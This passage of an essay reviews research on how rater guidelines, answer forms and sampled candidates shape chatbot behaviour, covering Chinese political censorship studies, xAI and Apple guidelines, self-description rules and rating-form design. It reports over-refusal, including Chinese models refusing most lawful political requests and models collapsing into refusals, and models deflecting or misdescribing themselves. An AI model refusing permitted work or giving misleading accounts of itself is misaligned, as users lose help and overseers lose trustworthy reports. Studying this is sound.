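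The models also refused about 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. They could distinguish criticism from mobilization when asked to classify the requests in Chinese, and three of the four classified such criticism correctly 95.2 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers restrict more than they need to because a missed violation hurts them more than a needless refusal. The 5 percent batch limit would give labeling contractors the same incentive, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

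The experiment can't isolate the effect of annotation. The cause could be the text a model first learned from, later training, explicit safety policies or a mixture of these. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a platform's content filter as refusals, and such a filter can stop an answer even if no rater influenced the model. The American models in the test refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Their developers presumably don't train raters under SAMR's standard, so some of the gap can arise without it, perhaps because a model treats political organizing in China as dangerous for the user. But the gap was about 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, and that difference is still unexplained.

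The models' release dates are a better clue to the annotation standard's influence than their refusal rates. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent. All of these Chinese models except DeepSeek date from 2023, before the standard had even been drafted, so it can't have caused their refusals. It may have put existing practice into writing, and the political entries on its risk list closely match the measures on generative AI that the government adopted in 2023. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before those measures took effect. Pan and Xu consider this suggestive but note that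 its academic origins could also explain the difference.

They also tried to rule out one rival explanation, that Chinese models refuse because they learned to from censored Chinese text. If that were the only cause, the language of the question should affect refusals more than where the model comes from. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and other models. That makes a deliberate restriction more likely, but it doesn't show whether the restriction comes from raters' labels, hand-written example answers or a filter.

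Refusal rates can also miss the kind of answer the standard seems to encourage. In a Chinese version of their experiment, Liu and colleagues found that models deflected in 23 percent of political answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with about 2 percent in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other places was much smaller in Chinese than in English. An English test that counts only refusals would therefore misrepresent how the models treat users in China. Pan and Xu also counted completely wrong answers, which DeepSeek gave about 22 percent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship or an ordinary hallucination, and one answer isn't enough to tell which.

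Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used material from Wikipedia, found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese between July and September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time. These low rates don't conflict with the higher ones, since most of Wikipedia has nothing to do with Chinese politics, and the topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China.

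To measure what annotation contributes, a researcher would need to train one copy of a model on labels made under the political rule and another on labels made without it, then test both with the outer filters switched off. A developer could do this fairly cheaply, but outsiders who can only query finished models can't.

### Political instructions at American companies

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and then judged how positive each description was. American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values, so political differences between models aren't only between China and the rest. American companies have no published national standard for raters, so the public learns about their political instructions mostly from journalists.

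The most detailed account is Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025. It describes internal documents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and draws on conversations with seven current and former employees. xAI required new raters, whom it calls "tutors", to review a document containing instructions to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", along with ten principles for rating responses from Grok, its chatbot. The principles included being unbiased, not moralizing and not following popular narratives uncritically. Grok was also supposed to avoid certain topics, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user raised them.

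The worked examples matter more than the principles because they set the rating. One example uses the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, gave a definition, and then added that racism is often systemic and that its effects may differ for marginalized groups. The document classes this as a violation because the word "however" undermines what should have been "a hard yes". A tutor has to mark the response down even if she considers the added points accurate and useful.

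In another example, a user asks what the US government is doing about the "border crisis". Grok lists government measures, and the document also rates this a violation, because the response leaves out the government's critics and doesn't give different viewpoints equal value. Yet the same document warns tutors against responses that find merit on both sides where there is none. Each instruction is reasonable by itself, but following both requires deciding which questions have two sides, and tutors start work with examples in which that decision has already been made.

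Four workers felt the training methods heavily favored right-wing beliefs, and one described the aim as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had worked in the industry before, called the political focus "very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

There is a decent reason for guidelines to include some rule about politics. A few hundred raters don't represent the electorate, and if each rewarded the answers that suited her own politics, the chatbot would pick up their average bias. Telling raters to set aside their own politics could reduce that bias. The xAI examples go further by specifying which answer to treat as correct on particular disputed questions.

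Whether the instructions changed Grok's politics is a separate question. According to FlowingData (2025), The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, although this is roughly where one would expect anti-"woke" labels to have the most effect. xAI could also change Grok's answers quickly, without collecting any labels, by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that one expert traced an apparent shift to the right that July to such a change.

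In September 2025 Politico reported on two versions of the guidelines for about 200 people who worked on Apple's AI models in Barcelona for a contractor, Transperfect. Apple denied the report. According to the summary in 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan, among others, to a list of "sensitive" topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It gave raters more detail on handling questions about Donald Trump, but didn't change how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

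Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false". Transperfect also denied the report, and said that it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the previous year, none of which had changed any policy. Neither statement disputes the specific edits, and both could be true if the companies count only a change in the model's intended behavior as a change of policy. The edits may still have affected the labels. A rater who marked a response as intolerant in January 2025 might have had no such category in April, and anyone who combined the data from the two months would see a drop in intolerance caused by the change to the form. Apple also said that it trains its own models and uses vendors to evaluate them, so it may have used these ratings to evaluate its models but not to train them directly.

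### What a chatbot may say about itself

Rules about politics and rules about self-description sometimes apply to the same sentence. Pan and Xu quote a typical refusal by ChatGLM, which apologized and said that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". This presents a refusal to answer a political question as a fact about the system. In a similar case shown to xAI's tutors, Grok was asked for its opinion of "Disney's diversity quota". It said that it had no personal opinions and then praised meaningful representation. The training document rated the response a violation, partly because of that contradiction.

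Many developers have decided in advance what a chatbot should say about itself. DeepMind barred Sparrow from pretending to have a body and from claiming a human identity or life history, feelings, preferences, opinions or religious beliefs. OpenAI includes a similar check in its rule-based rewards, a method in which a language model tests responses against short written statements and the results feed into the reward. One statement covers responses that claim emotions or personal opinions. The rule can take effect without a rater seeing the response.

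Such rules mix two kinds of claim. "I grew up in Leeds" is false when a chatbot says it, so a rule against it only enforces accuracy. But it is unsettled whether a chatbot that says "I have something like feelings" is wrong. Sparrow's raters could treat both statements as violations without having a view on whether the second is true.

The case for the rules is still strong, because a chatbot's claims about itself can deceive people. A person who believes that a chatbot is human, or that it misses her between conversations, may trust it too much, tell it more than she otherwise would, or keep talking to it when she would rather stop. Ordinary preference data could make this worse. Raters may like warm responses, and if those often include claims of affection, the reward model will learn to score such claims highly. A rule can stop raters' preference for warmth from training the chatbot to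 lie. Anthropic had a similar concern in 2022, when it warned its crowdworkers against rewarding an assistant that claimed to have a life of its own.

When a guideline settles how a chatbot should describe itself, the labels stop measuring which answer raters find kinder or more honest. Suppose a user who has just gone through a divorce asks the chatbot whether it ever feels lonely. One response is "No, I'm an AI and have no feelings." Another is "I don't know whether anything in me counts as loneliness, but I'm not a person, and I don't wait for you between chats." A rater may find the second kinder and more honest, but if the guideline treats any suggestion of feelings as a violation, she will choose the first. Even 10,000 labels like hers wouldn't show which answer users prefer. The company could find out by asking the same raters without the rule.

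The data also can't show whether the chatbot's denial is true, and giving raters more freedom in how they label answers wouldn't change that. A rater can judge whether an answer is kind, clear or suitably cautious, but she can't see into the model, so she can only guess from the text whether the answer is honest.

The denial itself might still be evidence, if models with feelings denied them less often than models without. The calculation is

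odds after a denial = odds before × P(denial if it has feelings) / P(denial if it has none)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has feelings. Without special training, a model with feelings would deny having them 40 percent of the time, and a model without them would do so 80 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) A denial then halves the odds that the model has feelings from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5 percent. If training pushes both rates to 99 percent, a denial is equally likely either way, and the chance stays at 10 percent however often the model repeats it. Training a chatbot to say it *had* feelings would make that claim just as uninformative.

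Removing the rule alone wouldn't make self-reports reliable. Language models learn from text by people who do have feelings, so a model without feelings could easily and convincingly claim to have them. Perez and Long made this point in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They proposed training models to answer questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, then testing whether that accuracy carries over to new kinds of question. Questions about feelings would come last, since nobody can check those answers directly.

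Later experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves, within narrow limits. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. A model did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior, which suggests that the first model used information the records didn't contain. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions.

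In Lindsey's experiments, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Training a model in what to say about itself can therefore hide a real ability to report on its workings, as well as create the appearance of one. None of these experiments shows that a model has feelings, and a chatbot that can sometimes detect an inserted concept may still be wrong about everything else in its own workings.

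A narrower rule could prevent most of the deception without deciding the open question. It would forbid a chatbot from claiming to be human, to have a life story or to be attached to the user, and would let raters reward an honest "I don't know" about the rest. A company would lose the simplicity of a flat denial, and some users would surely read more into the uncertainty than it justifies. But a flat denial is also a factual claim, and there is no obvious reason to exempt it from a guideline that puts truthfulness first.

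## The answer form: forced choices, single scores and no way to abstain

Even when a guideline leaves a question open, a rater has to fit her answer into a form. She might think that both responses about the deposit are poor, that they are about equally good, or that she doesn't know enough tenancy law to tell. If the form has only two buttons, each of these opinions becomes a vote for A or B.

### Having to pick a winner

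Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, partly on more than a million comparisons by its own raters. A rater wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to pick one, then marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

That last option combines two different judgments. One rater may have read both responses closely and found almost no difference, while another may not have known which was right. Both still had to pick a winner, and the reward model learned to score that winner higher.

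Meta then checked how often its reward models picked the same winner as the raters on comparisons outside the training data. Random guessing would match the raters 50 percent of the time.

| Rater's stated preference | Safety model on safety data | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
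| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The safety model did little better than chance on the weakest preferences. Weak preferences must also have been common, because accuracy over the whole test set was only 64.5 percent, while the four safety figures average 72.9 percent if each counts equally.

These results are from 2023, and newer reward models would probably do better on the clear cases. Whether they could do better on the weakest ones depends on whether raters were responding to subtle differences or choosing more or less arbitrarily. Asking the same people again is one way to find out. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of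 75 comparisons. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when testing models. The sample is small, but participants could have answered "about the same", so they had chosen to state these preferences. Weak preferences are presumably even less stable when raters have no such option.

### Two bad answers

A forced choice also hides whether either response is good enough. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, has buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of its votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and about 17 percent were "both are bad". In their account, each voter has a threshold r, the quality a response must reach before she accepts it. If the two responses have quality a and b, she votes "both are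 bad" when

max(a, b) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. On a form with two buttons, r has no effect. A rater who gives Response A a 4 and Response B a 6 will choose B whether her threshold is 3 or 8, although with a threshold of 8 she wouldn't want a tenant to receive either.

Chen and colleagues looked only at unchanged models and found that voters became harder to satisfy. For fourteen pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024. Individual voters also became harsher, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. Yet during 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the decisive votes. A form without the "both are bad" option would have shown almost no change, even as voters rejected both answers more often.

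Adding the button also creates a problem, because raters applied a different standard when giving the same verdict in 2023 than in 2024. Most of the trend disappeared when the researchers corrected for this shift using votes from the same month on other models that had not changed.

Arena's visitors are unpaid and follow no guideline, so paid raters might use such a button more or less often. But Meta's safety data suggest that they would need it. Meta's raters also recorded whether each response was safe, and in 35 percent of the comparisons Meta kept, both responses were unsafe. The raters still had to call one of them better, but the separate safety question recorded that neither was acceptable.

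### Whether a tie is worth recording

Developers have reasons to leave out ties. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely allow indifference, because a tie seems to give no useful information about either response. Some raters would also choose a tie to save effort. Ties also hardly help to rank models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 percent among pairs of models with many votes on Chatbot Arena, with most ties between closely matched models. Dropping the ties, splitting them or counting them against one model made little difference, and separating closely matched models still took thousands of votes.

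Ties may be more useful for learning what a person values. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish being indifferent from being torn. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone choosing between her mother and 1,000 other people is torn. A rater may be torn in a milder way between a letter that gets the deposit back and a response with the right deadline. If she has to choose, she may apply a rule of thumb, follow a bias or pick at random, and her label will look the same in each case.

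In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that such forced answers made learning much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the system needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences. This makes sense, since an undecided answer shows that a case lies near the boundary between two choices. The option helped even when it didn't distinguish being torn from being indifferent. But the simulated people behaved as the model assumed, whereas a real rater might say she is undecided because she is tired.

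### One score for many reasons

A rater with a clear preference may have several reasons for it, and a single score combines them all. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which reasons such scores reflect. They used 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

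Refusals lowered the score most. False statements and misrepresentations of information from the request lowered it much less. Training on these scores would punish a refusal far more than an invented fact. Harmful content and bad grammar had no measurable effect, but both appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the texts, so the experiment is weak evidence about their effects.

A further experiment suggests that raters missed many of the false statements, rather than noticing them and not minding much. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for confident texts. More assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers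 acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

So a vote for Response B in the deposit example could come from a rater who forgave the wrong deadline or from one who never noticed it. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, because the first rater expressed a view about what matters and the second needed help with checking.

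More detailed forms can recover some of the reasons for a preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, raters flagged invalid tasks, scored each response on five aspects and explained their preference in a sentence or two. But a rater's overall impression can affect every answer on a form. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that models had written for a different prompt. These were off topic but should have been about as accurate as the others, yet raters marked them down for factual errors.

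### Rating what one doesn't understand

Until December 2024, contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini could skip prompts they lacked the knowledge to judge. For example, someone without a scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

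Google then changed the rule. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they had no expertise in the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the prompt contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

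Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. This defense is partly reasonable, since someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is readable. Skipping also removes the hardest questions from the data if nobody else takes on the skipped prompts. But one contractor had thought the purpose of skipping was to pass the task to someone better qualified.

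The effect of the rule depends on what Google does with the notes, which it doesn't mention in its statement. Suppose ten people compare two answers about cardiology. Two know the subject and choose the correct answer. The other eight don't, and six of them choose the wrong answer because it sounds more confident. The wrong answer wins 6–4, but it would have lost 2–0 if those eight had been able to abstain. Random guesses would tend to cancel out, but the results for confident texts suggest that raters who can't check the facts will often favor the same wrong answer. The notes would let Google discount those eight votes.

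Google describes the ratings as a form of measurement, so it is also unclear whether they were ever used to train a reward model. The case is better evidence of how a company can remove "I can't judge this" from a form than of how that affected Gemini.

### The same posts on five forms

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which only the structure of the form differed. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone saw the same definitions and used one of five forms, assigned at random.

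| Form | Offensive | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One screen per tweet, with both categories | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

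The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, probably because raters could mark one category and move on without thinking about the other. Separate screens made them answer each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. When raters went through all their tweets twice, they used each category less if it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

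The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each form. For offensive language, predictions from the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with those of the other four models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four models' predictions agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). The single-screen model was also slightly less accurate on a test set that combined labels from all five forms, at 77 percent against 79 to 80 percent for the others.

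This is good evidence that the form changes labels and somewhat weaker evidence that it changes models. The differences in accuracy were small, and a model did no better on labels from its own form than on labels from the others, though it might have if it had learned that form's standard. The experiment also used yes-or-no labels and a small language model called BERT, so effects on chatbot preference data could be larger or smaller. The experiment can't show which form was best because there are no true answers to compare the labels with.

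Listening to responses instead of reading them can also change raters' judgments. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters who chose a winner put the two responses an average of 41.7 points apart on a 100-point scale when reading, but 27.9 points apart when listening.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

To detect opinions that raters made up on demand, Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters agreed with themselves. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

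In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 pairs, about 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those pairs had exactly the same prompt and response, so some of the other differences may have been justified. The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the model was also the same. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot, 4 were mistakes such as careless reading, and 1 was a real but unsettled view.

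One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to imagine an opinion that would explain this. Another rater gave scores of 87 and 54, on different occasions, to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could reasonably see that answer as balanced or as evasive, so the rater may have had a reason for each score.

The researchers sorted the ratings by their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which partly explains why they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as showing no opinion. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how common empty answers are overall. The scale may have caused some of the inconsistency. A rater who thinks a greeting is fine has little reason to choose 50 over 100, and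 might answer the same way every time if the options were "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using those two options for routine content.

The PluriHarms test included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases and were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the whole test had only seven pairs, including four in which one prompt was supposed to be worse.

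### What the 18.6 percent measures

The finding that filtering raters flips 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm comes from PluriHarms alone, and it uses a different measure of consistency. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / expected variance of her scores for random groups of prompts

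A value well below 1 means that a rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that much.

To imitate the small panels common in RLHF, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half on 11. The appendix doesn't convert these counts to percentages, but 17 reversals would be 18.6 percent of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6 percent of about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters would by itself have changed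 only about 11 percent of the verdicts. The appendix also reports no comparison with panels from a random half of the raters, which would probably have reversed some close verdicts too.

More seriously, the measure can penalize careful reading. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. For example, one person might ask about the risks of self-injury in order to avoid them, while another wants instructions. A rater who scores these requests at 20 and 90 will look less consistent than one who gives both a 90 because the subject is self-injury. This could also help explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. The filter may remove some people who had stable, well-considered opinions.

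Inattention probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so a company couldn't easily avoid it by recruiting different people. The paper leaves open whether filtering or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

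It also recommends a simpler change to the form, an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option that raters can use without penalty. Frequent use would point to unclear criteria or ambiguous prompts. A company could easily test the option by giving it to a random half of its raters and seeing which verdicts change. But it wouldn't catch every hidden disagreement. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would have no reason to choose "unsure", and she could pass every consistency test while interpreting the question differently from other raters.

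## The prompts and responses that raters never get to compare

Even a form with buttons for "tie", "unsure" and "both are bad" only lets raters judge the responses on the screen. The rater who wanted an answer that mentioned small claims court can reject both deposit letters, but she can't choose a response she isn't shown.

Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling, which means running a chatbot several times on the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is. At a temperature of 1, the wording varies between runs, but the substance often stays the same. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) sampled four replies from GPT-4o to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. None sent the user back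 to work, so a rater who thinks a good assistant would do that could not express this view by choosing among them.

### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how far this sameness departs from what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), with samples that matched the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose their favorite of four short responses to each. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all four. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for responses that reflected different values, then selected by hand one from each end of a value dimension and one that was balanced.

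Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. An earlier study with about 200 people per country suggested that these dimensions matter for chatbots. Its participants could describe a better response when none of the options suited them, and wrote their own answers to four prompts.

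In the main study, a traditional or survival choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular or self-expressive one as 1. Each person's average determined their position on both dimensions. People varied widely within every country, but the countries looked much alike, perhaps because the prompts weren't political.

The researchers then let 21 models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o classified where each answer fell relative to the balanced response, and it was right on 80 to 91 percent of the hand-labeled responses. In English, nearly every model's answers leaned secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' responses aligned with only 41 percent of human preferences.

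The 41 percent figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. Their average preferences were in the models' range or beyond it. This doesn't mean that only 41 percent of people liked what the models write. Participants chose Llama's default answer 61 percent of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India.

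The main analysis leaves those choices out because the default answer was usually secular or self-expressive, which often gave that side two of the four options. That is a fair reason, but it also discards more than half of the American choices, all of which favored a typical chatbot answer. When the researchers put the default answers back in, preferences shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the traditional–secular dimension stayed balanced. The finding that people vary much more than models do seems solid. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure of 41 percent, and it applies only to English. Models showed a weaker tilt in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

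### How often the missing option turns up

A set of candidates "covers" a value if at least one response expresses it. With ordinary sampling, sets of four covered traditional values 15 percent of the time and survival values 30 percent of the time, averaged across models. If every response had the same independent chance p of being traditional, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^4

and a coverage of 15 percent means that p is about 4 percent. At that rate, a rater would have to read about 23 responses to a prompt for a 60 percent chance of seeing a traditional one. Changing the temperature is no reliable fix, because more randomness in the words doesn't necessarily produce more variety in the values.

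Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, where having one kind of response in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither. For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o now wrote one reply that suggested taking five minutes to start the task and another that defended slowing down. The models could evidently write the missing responses but rarely did so by default.

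The paper gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that speaks to their beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". Others would prefer a secular one, such as "Remember that healing takes time". The researchers didn't test this prompt, but if a chatbot offered spiritual comfort at the 4 percent rate, about 920 of every 1,000 pairs of responses would contain two secular replies, 77 would contain one of each, and one or two would contain only spiritual replies.

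A religious rater who gets two secular replies will pick the warmer or better written one. Her label is sincere, but it only concerns warmth or style. Almost everything the company learns about spiritual comfort has to come from the 77 mixed pairs. Learning which users want which kind of comfort is even harder. A rater who made 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, would see one or two mixed pairs, and she might decide those on style too. If the chatbot never offered spiritual comfort, hiring more raters wouldn't help, because their comparisons still wouldn't determine the score of such a reply.

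### Training on a wider choice

To test how the candidate responses affect training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and varied only the responses. One version had four ordinary samples from a single Llama model, one had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one had negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o labeled every version by choosing the response that best expressed a given value. This simulated a rater with one fixed preference, unconstrained by guidelines or reviewers, so if training failed to pick up the preference, the candidate responses were the likely cause.

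The table gives the results for the larger of two Llama models after direct preference optimization. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the trained model expressed the target value better than the original model did, so 50 percent means no change.

| Target value | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
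| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Drawing on 21 models barely helped, since they favor similar values. The wider choice also helped with the values that models already favor, which makes sense because a comparison can train a model to be more secular only if one response is more secular than the other.

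Zhang and colleagues say the improvement holds for every method and value, but their results contain an exception. When they put ten example choices in the prompt instead of training the model, the smaller Llama scored 42.8 percent on survival values with negatively correlated samples and 49.4 percent with the responses from 21 models. GPT-4o both labeled the data and graded the results, which is fine for testing whether a preference can be learned but doesn't show that people would like the resulting model. Zhang and colleagues consider their positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested only two dimensions.

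When the researchers used reinforcement learning to push models towards traditional or survival values, the models trained on ordinary samples tended to collapse into refusals. Some answered almost everything with "no" unless the researchers applied a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The team then used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The instructions were descriptive in Röttger's sense and told raters to ignore what the company might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how a group splits on each one. But Llama wrote all the candidate responses, so their "diverse values" are limited to those in Llama's output.

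### When every option is a refusal

Safety training can narrow the choice much further. The four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 86.1 percent of English requests for help with lawful political activity in China. If a developer independently sampled two responses to such a request from a model with that refusal rate, both would be refusals at least 74 percent of the time. When both are refusals, a rater who wants a practical plan for a petition can only pick the better one, and her label is used to train the next model to refuse more gracefully.

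In this way a company's content policy limits the evidence for changing it. Raters who follow the policy teach the model to refuse, and the trained model then supplies the responses for the next round. Even if the company deletes the rule from its guideline, the new raters have little except refusals to compare. Suppose DeepMind had dropped Sparrow's rule against specific legal advice and asked raters which responses they preferred. A chatbot that had already learned the rule would seldom write a ready-to-send letter, so few raters could choose one. The labels would contain almost no sign that raters wanted such letters, and a reader could easily mistake that for agreement with the old rule.

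A company can widen what raters compare by including responses that its current model wouldn't normally produce. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to prompts about contested values. OpenAI generated three of the four to cover different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. It then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Chatbots are often cautious about several of these subjects, so responses sampled from a model in the ordinary way might have given participants much less to disagree about.

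OpenAI still decided what people could choose from. It selected the prompts, and it acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which covers the resulting dataset, reports that a model listed points of view on the ideal answer and a model then wrote responses to match them. If a view was left out or a bold one was toned down, participants couldn't correct that in their rankings. They could add their own criteria for a good response, but nobody else saw those additions, so only the person who wrote each one rated it.

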